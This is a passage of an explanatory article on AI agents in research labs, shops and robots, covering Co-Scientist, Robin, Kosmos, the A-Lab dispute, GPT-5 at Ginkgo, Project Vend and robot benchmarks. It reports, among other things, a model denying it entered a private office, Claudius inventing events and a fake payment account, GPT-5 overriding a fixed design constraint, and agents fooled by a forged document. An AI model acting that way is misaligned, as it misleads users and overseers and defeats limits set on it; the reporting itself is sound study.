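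Steven O'Reilly, a scientist quoted in *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, objected that there was nothing new about the liver drugs. Google DeepMind replied that only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis, and that such papers are hard to find. Both can be right. Co-Scientist didn't discover the link, but picking it out was still useful, because a link in the literature doesn't guarantee success. One of Peltz's targets had looked good in two mouse studies but failed in the organoids.

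### The bacterial gene puzzle

The third test required no new experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Cf-PICIs travel in a shell like that of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, but the shell has no tail and can't get into a cell without one. The researchers wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached very different species of bacteria.

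Penadés's group had already found the answer but had not published it. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that the cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so a new tail gives access to a new species. In Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés says that his group realised it should test the system on a question the group had already explored. The researchers could then compare the system's proposals with an answer that wasn't available online.

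Researchers gave Co-Scientist a page of background and two papers. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs, a type of mobile DNA found in bacteria, interact with the tails of many different phages (viruses that infect bacteria).

The objection to this result is that one of the two papers, published by Penadés's group in 2023, had already reported that cf-PICIs take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell, but they later learned that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist therefore already had most of the answer, and may have got the rest right by overlooking the supposed limit that had held the researchers back.

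Penadés accepts much of this. He says that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system put them together. His group also found some of the other proposals useful. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) examine the top five hypotheses in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* and report that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

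This seems a fair defence of Co-Scientist as a tool for connecting published facts, but it undermines the popular comparison between two days of computing and ten years of human work. In those years, researchers discovered cf-PICIs, published the 2023 paper and ran the experiments that showed the answer was right. Co-Scientist used the discovery and the paper but ran none of the experiments.

### One loop with Robin

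In the leukaemia tests, Co-Scientist only made proposals. Robin also receives the results and uses them to make new proposals. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness with few treatments.

Robin has three specialised agents. Crow does short literature searches, Falcon writes long reports on single candidates, and Finch analyses data. At first, another agent coordinated them, but it nearly always called them in the same order, so the developers replaced it with a fixed script.

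Robin was given only the name of the disease. It drew on 151 papers to propose ten biological mechanisms that might contribute to the disease, each with a laboratory test. The mechanism it ranked first involved a layer of cells behind the retina that swallow and digest worn-out pieces of the eye's light-sensing cells. The cells in this layer do this less well in people with the disease, so Robin proposed looking for drugs that would make them swallow more.

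After a search of about 400 more papers, Robin suggested 30 existing drugs or drug combinations. These also went into a tournament. Its formula gives each candidate a strength s, so that the chance of A beating B is

s_A / (s_A + s_B).

This is the same as the Elo formula if s = 10^(rating/400), but Robin estimates all the strengths together after the matches, while Elo adjusts them after each match. Thirty candidates make 435 possible pairs, and Robin compares a random 300 of them.

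The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed a prompt that another model had written from experts' choices between pairs of Robin's candidates. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as chance would produce. When the judge saw the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, but neither this consistency nor its agreement with the experts shows that the choices were right.

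The researchers tested the top five candidates. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads that were easier to get and that glow once a cell has swallowed them. They gave the cells each drug for an hour, added the beads, waited three hours and measured the glow of thousands of cells in each sample. One candidate, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, clearly made the cells swallow more beads. Robin's literature search had included a paper reporting a similar effect in cells from human donors.

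Finch then analysed the measurements. Analysing such data requires judgement, for example about which signals come from dead cells, and Finch's choices can vary between runs. Robin can therefore run Finch up to ten times and look for findings that most of the runs share.

Robin next suggested measuring which genes Y-27632 switched on. The researchers did the experiment, and Finch found that a gene for removing fats from cells had become three times as active. The researchers also tested ten drugs from a second list that Robin proposed. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma. Other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the "wet" form of macular degeneration, but according to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had suggested treating the dry form by using them to make these cells swallow more.

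In Finch's analysis, cells given ripasudil swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells. A human scientist who analysed the same experiment got 1.75 times. Both found that the drug worked, but they differed widely on the size of the effect. The scientist also removed background glow, but there was very little of it, so that step doesn't seem to explain the gap. The human analysis exposed the problem, which running Finch many times wouldn't necessarily have done, since every run could make the same mistake.

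The claim that ripasudil was better than Y-27632 is also weakly supported. Ghareeb and colleagues took their doses from the literature, so they used five times as much ripasudil (100 micromolar versus 20). They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses.

The published version has more evidence. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) reports another test in retinal cells taken directly from human tissue, and Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful drug, KL001. Neither drug has been through a clinical trial for dry macular degeneration.

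### What people contributed

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, quoted in Clinical Laboratory International, sees the two systems as part of a move towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes one continuous workflow. But in that workflow, people grew the cells, chose the doses, replaced the material the cells had to swallow, prepared the raw genetic data and wrote Finch's instructions. Robin's experimental plans were outlines, not step-by-step protocols.

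According to Nature Asia, the Co-Scientist and Robin teams both stress that their systems are meant to work with researchers and that a scientist would always be involved.

A bigger problem in measuring the quality of the proposals is that oncologists chose which ones to test. They picked five leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist's list of 30, and three worked. If 18 of the 30 would have worked, five random picks would also have included three successes on average. If only six would have worked, random picks would have averaged one success, and the other two would be due to the oncologists' selection. The results don't distinguish these cases, because nobody tested the other 25 drugs. The selection could even have made the system look worse, if the untested drugs would have worked more often than the tested ones.

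Six oncologists also gave high marks to 78 of Co-Scientist's written proposals for cancer drugs, but another oncologist had already removed the implausible ones. In the liver test, experts had likewise chosen Co-Scientist's three targets from 15 hypotheses, so the comparison with Peltz was between a scientist working alone and scientists working with Co-Scientist.

Human choice had less influence on Robin's first round because the researchers took its five top-ranked candidates, though experts' preferences had shaped the judge that ranked them.

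Testing a random sample of the proposals alongside the ones that people choose would show how often the unfiltered proposals are wrong. Including a few low-ranked proposals would also show whether the ratings predict laboratory results. But each extra test costs money, so scientists prefer to test the candidates they believe in. How ripasudil was chosen doesn't matter to a patient who might benefit from it, but anyone planning to let agents choose experiments without a scientist needs to know that error rate, and tests of only the chosen proposals don't provide it.

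### An audit of Kosmos

Edison Scientific's Kosmos, a later system from several of Robin's developers, gives a better idea of how often such agents are wrong. A scientist gives it an existing data set and a broad question, and it works for up to 12 hours without ordering new experiments. In each cycle, it starts up to ten data-analysis and literature-search tasks and adds the results to a shared store of findings, which it uses to decide what to do next. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

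Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists whether each was true. The experts couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to do their own analysis or search the literature. This made the audit much stricter than checking the citations. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but accuracy varied widely by type of statement. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

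| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Kosmos interprets its findings in the synthesis statements, so these are often what readers most want to know. There are only 19 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The developers also selected the three reports themselves, though they describe them as representative.

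Some errors in synthesis come from errors in its source material. If a synthesis combined one analysis with one claim from the literature, and was right whenever both were, it would be right about 70% of the time at the rates in the table. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that Kosmos also draws wrong conclusions from correct findings, although the sample is too small to be sure.

One of its reports is an example. Kosmos analysed data on chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and its results closely matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. Nine of its top 15 chemicals were also in theirs. The cooled brains had more of certain building blocks of DNA and RNA, which cells can either recycle or make from scratch. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling them, and ruled out production from scratch. But as Mitchener and colleagues themselves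 point out, the data gave only the amount of each chemical at one moment, and settling the question would have required measurements over time.

Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did about six months of their research. A calculation based on the number of papers and analyses gave about four months. Neither estimate subtracts the time needed to find the mistakes, and the audit found about seven mistakes per report. The citations help readers find them, since a reader can open the code or paper behind a doubtful statement. They help least with a synthesis, because Kosmos can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct analysis and a correct paper.

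## Robotic laboratories directed by AI: the A-Lab and OpenAI's work with Ginkgo

People had to carry out Robin's experiments, but in the two laboratories described here, software chooses the experiments and robots do most of the work. A badly chosen experiment can therefore use up material before anyone has reviewed the choice. The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, heats mixtures of powders to make solid compounds for uses such as batteries. At Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston, robots mix and test tiny amounts of liquid, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to choose the mixtures.

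### How the A-Lab read its own results

Calculations can predict stable compounds much faster than chemists can make them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) tested whether robots could make compounds fast enough to keep pace with the predictions. They gave the A-Lab 58 predicted compounds as targets and originally reported that it had made 41 of them in 17 days.

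At that time, several narrower programs shared the decisions, with no language-model agent in charge. One program proposed up to five recipes for each target by looking for similar materials in a collection of 33,343 published recipes. Robot arms weighed and mixed the powders, put them in a furnace, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program worked out which reactions had taken place and planned a new recipe to avoid the unhelpful ones.

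The atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern, which scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles. The measurement is therefore a graph with peaks, whose positions and heights depend on the crystal's structure. A mixture gives the peaks of all its components on one graph. The A-Lab's software read these graphs in two stages:

1. A neural network, trained on simulated graphs, named the compounds that were probably present. The software ran it 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.
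2. A second program started from the structures of those compounds and calculated the graph they should produce. It then adjusted details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated graph was as close as possible to the measured one. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement.

The software had no measured graphs of the targets for comparison, so it used graphs simulated from their predicted structures. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues also trained the refinement program on only eight graphs, all from samples of the same compound.

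### The dispute over what the robots had made

Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told VentureBeat that some of the calculated graphs were "utterly, completely different" from the measured ones. He and others then examined all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that none of them was new.

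The most common problem concerned the order of the atoms. One target contained magnesium, nickel, titanium and oxygen, with the magnesium and nickel in separate, fixed positions. Chemists already knew a material with the same composition in which those two metals share the same positions at random. The A-Lab team reported making the ordered version without ruling out the known one. The two arrangements look nearly identical in X-ray measurements when the atoms have similar numbers of electrons, as tin and antimony do. Five of the claimed compounds were close relatives of Naples yellow, a lead and antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used in several variants.

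Leeman and colleagues looked for four kinds of error in the 36 products that the paper classed as full successes. In 24 cases they found no evidence for the predicted order, and in 18 the calculated graph fitted very badly. In 8, the structure used for the fit was not the one predicted, and 3 compounds were already in the standard database. Only one product had none of these errors. It has the same composition as a natural mineral that other researchers described in 2023, after Szymanski and colleagues submitted their paper.

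Leeman and colleagues also objected that the A-Lab looked for evidence that it had made the target without also checking whether known compounds could explain the same graph. Some later systems do look for evidence against their own hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 18 experiments on thin crystalline films, including some that they expected to fail. They found that good films grew only between about 650 and 690 °C, and that crystallisation began abruptly at a threshold temperature.

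Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, conceded in December 2023 that a person could do a better refinement, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title, which was originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and could not settle 4, so the official count is now 36 of 57 targets.

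The correction withdraws the claim of discovery but keeps most of the claim that the robots made their target materials, partly because it counts a disordered version of a target as a success. Disorder was the critics' most common complaint. This standard is fair for testing whether a laboratory can produce a given composition, but poor for finding new materials. By this standard the software was right in 36 of 40 cases, though establishing this took outside critics and a long manual analysis.

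Nobody disputed that the robots worked, and Leeman and colleagues called that part impressive. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, faults interrupted an average of about 3.9% of operations. Most were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. Each fault paused the task until a person dealt with it, while the rest of the laboratory kept running. When the software misread a graph, it recorded the target as made and moved on to the next without pausing. It also skipped later experiments based on the reactions it had already identified, so a misreading could have made it rule out a good recipe.

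### The A-Lab in 2026

The A-Lab now has a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, from July 2026, reports that work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out after midnight. If the robots can't reset themselves, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. People still set the direction of the research. According to the article, the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, which leaves people little chance of checking every result as it arrives.

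A second version of the A-Lab works inside a sealed box of nitrogen, because its materials react with traces of water in the air. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solids that conduct lithium well enough for a new kind of battery. Two agents running on GPT-5 proposed the experiments. One looked for surprising results, suggested a cause and designed an experiment to test it. The other looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to untried combinations of elements. After 289 samples, the second agent began choosing from a shortlist that a conventional statistical program had drawn up.

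As results accumulated, the number of samples that were both fairly pure and good conductors rose from one of the first 75 (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). With so few successes, the rise could be due to chance. If five successes were split at random between two equal groups, the later group would get at least four of them nearly one time in five. The campaign is better evidence that agents can keep a laboratory supplied with sensible experiments, since it covered 352 samples and 72% of the possible pairs of 19 metals.

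The lab wasn't fully automatic. People sealed each X-ray sample under plastic film so it could be taken to a machine outside the box, and the conductivity tests were only partly automated. Fei and colleagues say full automation was possible, but that cost, robustness and flexibility were reasons against it.

### GPT-5 and a recipe for making protein

Cell-free protein synthesis produces proteins without growing modified cells, which makes it useful for quick tests. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the liquid that contains their protein-making machinery, called the lysate. They add DNA with instructions for the protein they want, along with salts, building blocks and a source of energy, and the mixture produces the protein. The method is expensive, and the many ingredients affect one another in ways that are hard to predict.

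OpenAI and Ginkgo tried to make it cheaper. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate, a plastic tray with 384 small wells. Each plate tests 78 mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. A program checks the design and rejects it if the laboratory couldn't run it.
3. Ginkgo's software converts the design into commands, and robots put 20 microlitres of liquid, less than half a drop, into each well.
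4. The plate usually stays at 30 °C for 20 hours, and then a machine measures how brightly each well glows.
5. GPT-5 gets the results, writes a notebook entry about them and designs the next plates.

The glow comes from the product, a green protein derived from a jellyfish. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that biology experiments are usually hard to design and verify, and the team chose this protein because its signal is fast and unambiguous. Each plate had wells with known amounts of the purified protein, so the software could convert brightness into grams. The A-Lab had no such reference for its targets. Nobody seems to have disputed what Ginkgo's robots measured.

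The loop ran for six rounds over six months and tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a Stanford group had achieved. Michael Jewett, who leads that group, called the result "a pretty big deal".

### Where the saving came from

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces. The Stanford recipe cost $1,676 a litre and produced 2.4 grams, while the new one cost about $1,283 and produced 3.04 grams. The lower cost per litre and the higher yield each account for about half of the saving per gram.

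According to the preprint's figures, about four fifths of the reduction in cost per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. The standard protocol used the same amounts of both in every well, and those amounts were already lower than Stanford's. This part of the saving therefore seems to be due more to the people who set up the protocol than to GPT-5, although GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that gave a good yield with less of these expensive ingredients.

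The cause of the improvement in later rounds is also unclear. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA design. GPT-5 then got internet access, tools for data analysis and a copy of the Stanford paper. Performance jumped in the fourth round, and any of these changes could have helped. GPT-5 did contribute ideas of its own, since it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients in the Stanford recipe before seeing the paper.

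People wrote all the programs for moving the robots, made the lysate, bought the ingredients GPT-5 specified, prepared the solutions and loaded the machines. In the first round, GPT-5's notes flagged large differences in results between copies of the same mixture. Staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several that were forming solids or hard to dispense accurately. The typical variation within a plate, which had exceeded 40% on some early plates, fell to 17%.

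People also ran the record-setting test, filling larger tubes by hand. The winning mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in those tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in the plates. Stanford's earlier record also came from tubes, so the comparison is fair. But the gap between plates and tubes shows that a test convenient for robots can differ a good deal from the conditions that matter. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, nine were detectable, six of them in amounts large enough to see in a standard laboratory test.

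### Checking a design before it runs

The program checked that each of GPT-5's designs used only available ingredients in permitted volumes and had the right layout, the four copies and the control wells. It was meant to stop what OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls "paper experiments", designs that look plausible as text but that robots can't carry out. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed because some would fail the check.

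Two flawed plates got through the check. On one, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. Jiao seems to have been describing the same plate when she said GPT-5 had set the amount of water to a negative number. Staff noticed the problem but ran the plate anyway at the larger volume, and the team then tightened the check. On the other plate, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well, and no protein formed.

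The check couldn't catch the problem with the second plate. Two sugars in a well can be dispensed, so the design was valid, but no biologist would have expected it to work. A rule requiring certain essential ingredients would have caught it, but somebody has to think of the rule first. Smith and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the plates they ran were flawed, but that figure covers only designs that had already passed the check.

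They also tried a less rigid review in the first three rounds, when another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored each design. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and results kept improving in two later rounds without scoring. A fixed list of rules was evidently more useful here than a model's scores.

### A funder's test

The Ginkgo project doesn't show how well GPT-5 reasons about experiments, because an ordinary search program might also have found a cheaper recipe if it could try almost 30,000 mixtures. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research for the British government, tested AI agents' reasoning about experiments in simulations. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) put a team of agents into five imaginary worlds, each with about five scientific laws unlike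 those on Earth. The agents had to discover the laws with simulated instruments.

Newer models did much better than older ones, but unevenly. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the imaginary chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three. The scoring was generous, since it took the best of three attempts and didn't penalize false laws. In some early runs, agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard that as cheating, since old results are useful evidence, but they had to isolate each run to keep the test fair.

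In a second test, agents had to find the best alloy of 40 ingredients from noisy measurements, with a penalty for running many experiments. Letting them write their own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little. When the agents could write programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. That difference hardly matters in a simulation, but one heating cycle in the nitrogen-filled A-Lab takes about 21 hours. If experiments ran one at a time, 159 would take about 139 days and 35 would take about 31.

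Rowstron and Chadha concluded that such systems are worth testing seriously on research problems, and that the systems' instruments, memory and limits matter as well as the model. They noted that their tests did not involve a real laboratory.

### What kept mistakes cheap

The A-Lab and Ginkgo both gave their models a short menu of choices:

| | A-Lab in nitrogen | Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | a small crucible of powder | 20 microlitres of liquid |
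| The model chooses | the elements and their proportions, and sometimes the temperature | the amounts of listed ingredients |
| People or fixed programs set | the robots' movements, and otherwise the temperature | the robots' movements, the DNA and the lysate |
| Main wait | about 21 hours of heating | usually 20 hours of incubation |

A model limited to these choices can waste a sample, but it can't send a robot arm to the wrong place. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, had a token that let it delete anything in the account. In the original A-Lab, the machines were also on their own network, and only the control computer could reach the internet.

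Small volumes made failure cheap at Ginkgo. At the winning recipe's price, the ingredients in one well cost about 3 cents, so a ruined plate wasted about $10 of ingredients, plus the plastic and a day's wait. Nobody can recover a spoiled well, but replacing it costs almost nothing. A failed powder at the A-Lab is a bigger loss because it takes up furnace space for most of a day, although up to six samples can share a furnace.

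The nitrogen box is there mainly to protect the samples from the air. It should also contain a spill. But it makes repairs harder, because people have to work through gloves built into its walls. The designers put the equipment that needs the most attention near the sides, where people can reach it.

The choice of materials mattered too. The original A-Lab excluded radioactive elements, mercury and arsenic, though not lead, which several of its targets contained. Ginkgo used a lysate instead of living bacteria, and its staff supplied the DNA, so GPT-5 could change how the robots made the protein but not which protein they made. Small wells would offer much less protection if the product were a toxin. OpenAI acknowledges that models able to improve laboratory methods may have implications for biosecurity.

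The closest thing to an accident record is the A-Lab's list of faults. The lab lost about 0.5% of its first 2,455 samples, or roughly a dozen, when crucibles broke, and a person had to remove each one and mark it as gone in the software. The other mishaps in these accounts are jams, spills and Ginkgo's two bad plates. The lack of anything more serious is some evidence that the limits worked, but the accounts are mostly papers about results, written by the people who ran the laboratories, and could easily omit a near miss.

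## Language models in charge of shops and robots

At Ginkgo, GPT-5 could choose only what went into each well, and a program checked its choices before the robots acted. Outside laboratories, models have been given less restricted jobs, such as running a small shop, delivering butter in an office and steering a humanoid robot. Most of these tests are small. The shop is the only one that used a team of agents, since a single model controlled each robot.

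### A shop in the lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco lunchroom for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and used the messaging service Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also search the web, keep notes and email wholesalers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, played the wholesalers and sent people to restock the shop.

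Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes, a fad among the staff, for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to send their money to an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into many discounts and some free goods.

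Claudius had plenty of signs that it was going wrong. Its balance was falling, and people pointed out its mistakes. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but began offering them again within days. The shop had no equivalent of the tests on the Bun port, which kept failing until an agent fixed the code, so nothing stopped Claudius from repeating a mistake it had admitted.

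On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after recognizing that it was April Fools' Day and inventing a meeting at which somebody had explained its behavior as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

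Claude 3.7 was a strong programmer for its time. Augment used it with an OpenAI model to build an agent that Augment ranked first among open-source agents on SWE-bench Verified. But that benchmark tests bug fixing, where the goal is fixed and nobody sends the agent messages to persuade it to abandon the right answer.

### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the shop's second phase, in which it did much better. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it customer records, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing money in a given week became rare.

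Claudius also got two colleagues. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.

After Seymour arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop more than discounts because it gives up the whole price. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that Seymour "wasn't much help" and might even have been a hindrance.

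Both agents ran on the same model and tended to miss the same things. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months ahead, both were ready to sign. An employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Bun's reviewers were Claude agents checking the work of other Claude agents, but they could compare that work with the old program, while Seymour had only its own judgement to rely on.

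Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. Claudius now had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, and new tools helped it do so. Its prices became higher and its waiting times longer, but both were more realistic. Clothius was also a success, and Anthropic thinks this was because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. The supervisor does not seem to have helped.

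Anthropic made that judgement without a controlled comparison. The models, tools, instructions and staff all changed during the same months, and customers had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. Claudius received a forged document saying the company's board had suspended Seymour's powers, and passed it to Seymour. Seymour discussed it with Claudius and accepted it. Everything in the shop became free, because the forgery had fooled both the manager and the agent it supervised.

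Andon Labs has since moved from a vending machine to a café. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive and other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. It also says that agents hire staff and pass labour inspections with no human decision-maker. That would be a real advance on running a vending machine, but it doesn't show whether the café makes money or how often people have to step in to fix problems.

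### Passing the butter

Andon Labs has also tested models in a robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms. Many household robots combine a language model that plans with another model that turns the plan into movements, and the researchers wanted to test only the planning. The language model picked simple commands, such as driving forward, taking a photo or going to a point on the map, while the robot's own software steered around obstacles.

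There were six tasks:

- Find some packages near the exit.
- Work out which package contains butter, from a label about keeping it cold.
- Notice that the person who asked for the butter has left their desk, and ask where they are or keep looking.
- Wait until the person has taken the butter before going back to the charger.
- Reach the kitchen in stages of no more than four metres.
- Make a complete delivery within 15 minutes.

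Each model tried each task five times, for a total of 30 runs per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 12 successes (40%), followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 11 and GPT-5 with 9. Three people steered the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand, and averaged 95%. The differences among the top three models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the people is too large to be explained that way.

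None of the six models detected that the person had moved. They also did badly at waiting. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived. People managed this task only 67% of the time, so the messaging system may have caused some of the failures. On long routes, the models kept choosing points in a straight line to the target without accounting for walls. Opus 4.1 still reached the kitchen in three of five attempts, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck, because the robot drifted around the corner after repeated failures.

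Models also drove the robot down stairs. They avoided stairs when told that the robot had wheels, but they often couldn't distinguish stairs from a ramp. In one case, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people about them, and it went off the edge. A robot has to move to get a better look at something, so even checking can cause an accident, whereas a coding agent can open a file without changing anything.

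### A robot dog, an arm and a humanoid

Tests of newer models have used different robots and tasks, so they can't show how much of the 55-point gap between Gemini and people has closed. They show rapid progress, though it is slowest where a robot has to handle objects precisely.

Anthropic tried Claude on a robot dog twice. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 later completed five tasks in about 12 minutes on average, over three trials. Two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, had finished four of those tasks in 2025. The team with Claude's help took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361, while Opus 4.7 did the same four in under 10. A researcher's only role in the Opus 4.7 trials was to plug in the laptop, type the first instruction and approve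 commands.

Those tasks were mostly programming, such as reading the dog's camera and writing code to recognise a beach ball. Opus 4.7 failed to make the dog push the ball back to its starting point. The employees' programs for this had failed too, although people could do it with a controller after some practice. A ball rolls off course, so whoever is pushing it has to see the error and correct the next push. Claude got the dog behind the ball but controlled the push poorly.

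GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble with precise work when it controlled a robot arm in September 2026. It put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese article on early experiments with the model. Astra chose where the arm should go, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, it was too slow and kept the robot going for only five seconds.

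*2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (虎嗅网, 2026) lists speed, cost and precision among Astra's weaknesses, and adds that the model may fail to detect when the actual state differs from the expected one. The models in Butter-Bench made the same kind of mistake at the empty desk.

The largest of these tests used a simulated humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, let it keep any notes and code it had written, and then scored it on ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models together put five dishes into a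 dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

A simulation also allows practice without breaking real objects. A different choice of tasks can produce a very different score. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that the same two models both scored zero for physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on jobs such as making milk tea and coffee.

### Safe answers, unsafe actions

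*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to answer in text. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and acted much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

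In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, so misunderstanding doesn't explain every failure. Anyone relying on the robot's account would have been misled in most of the simulations.

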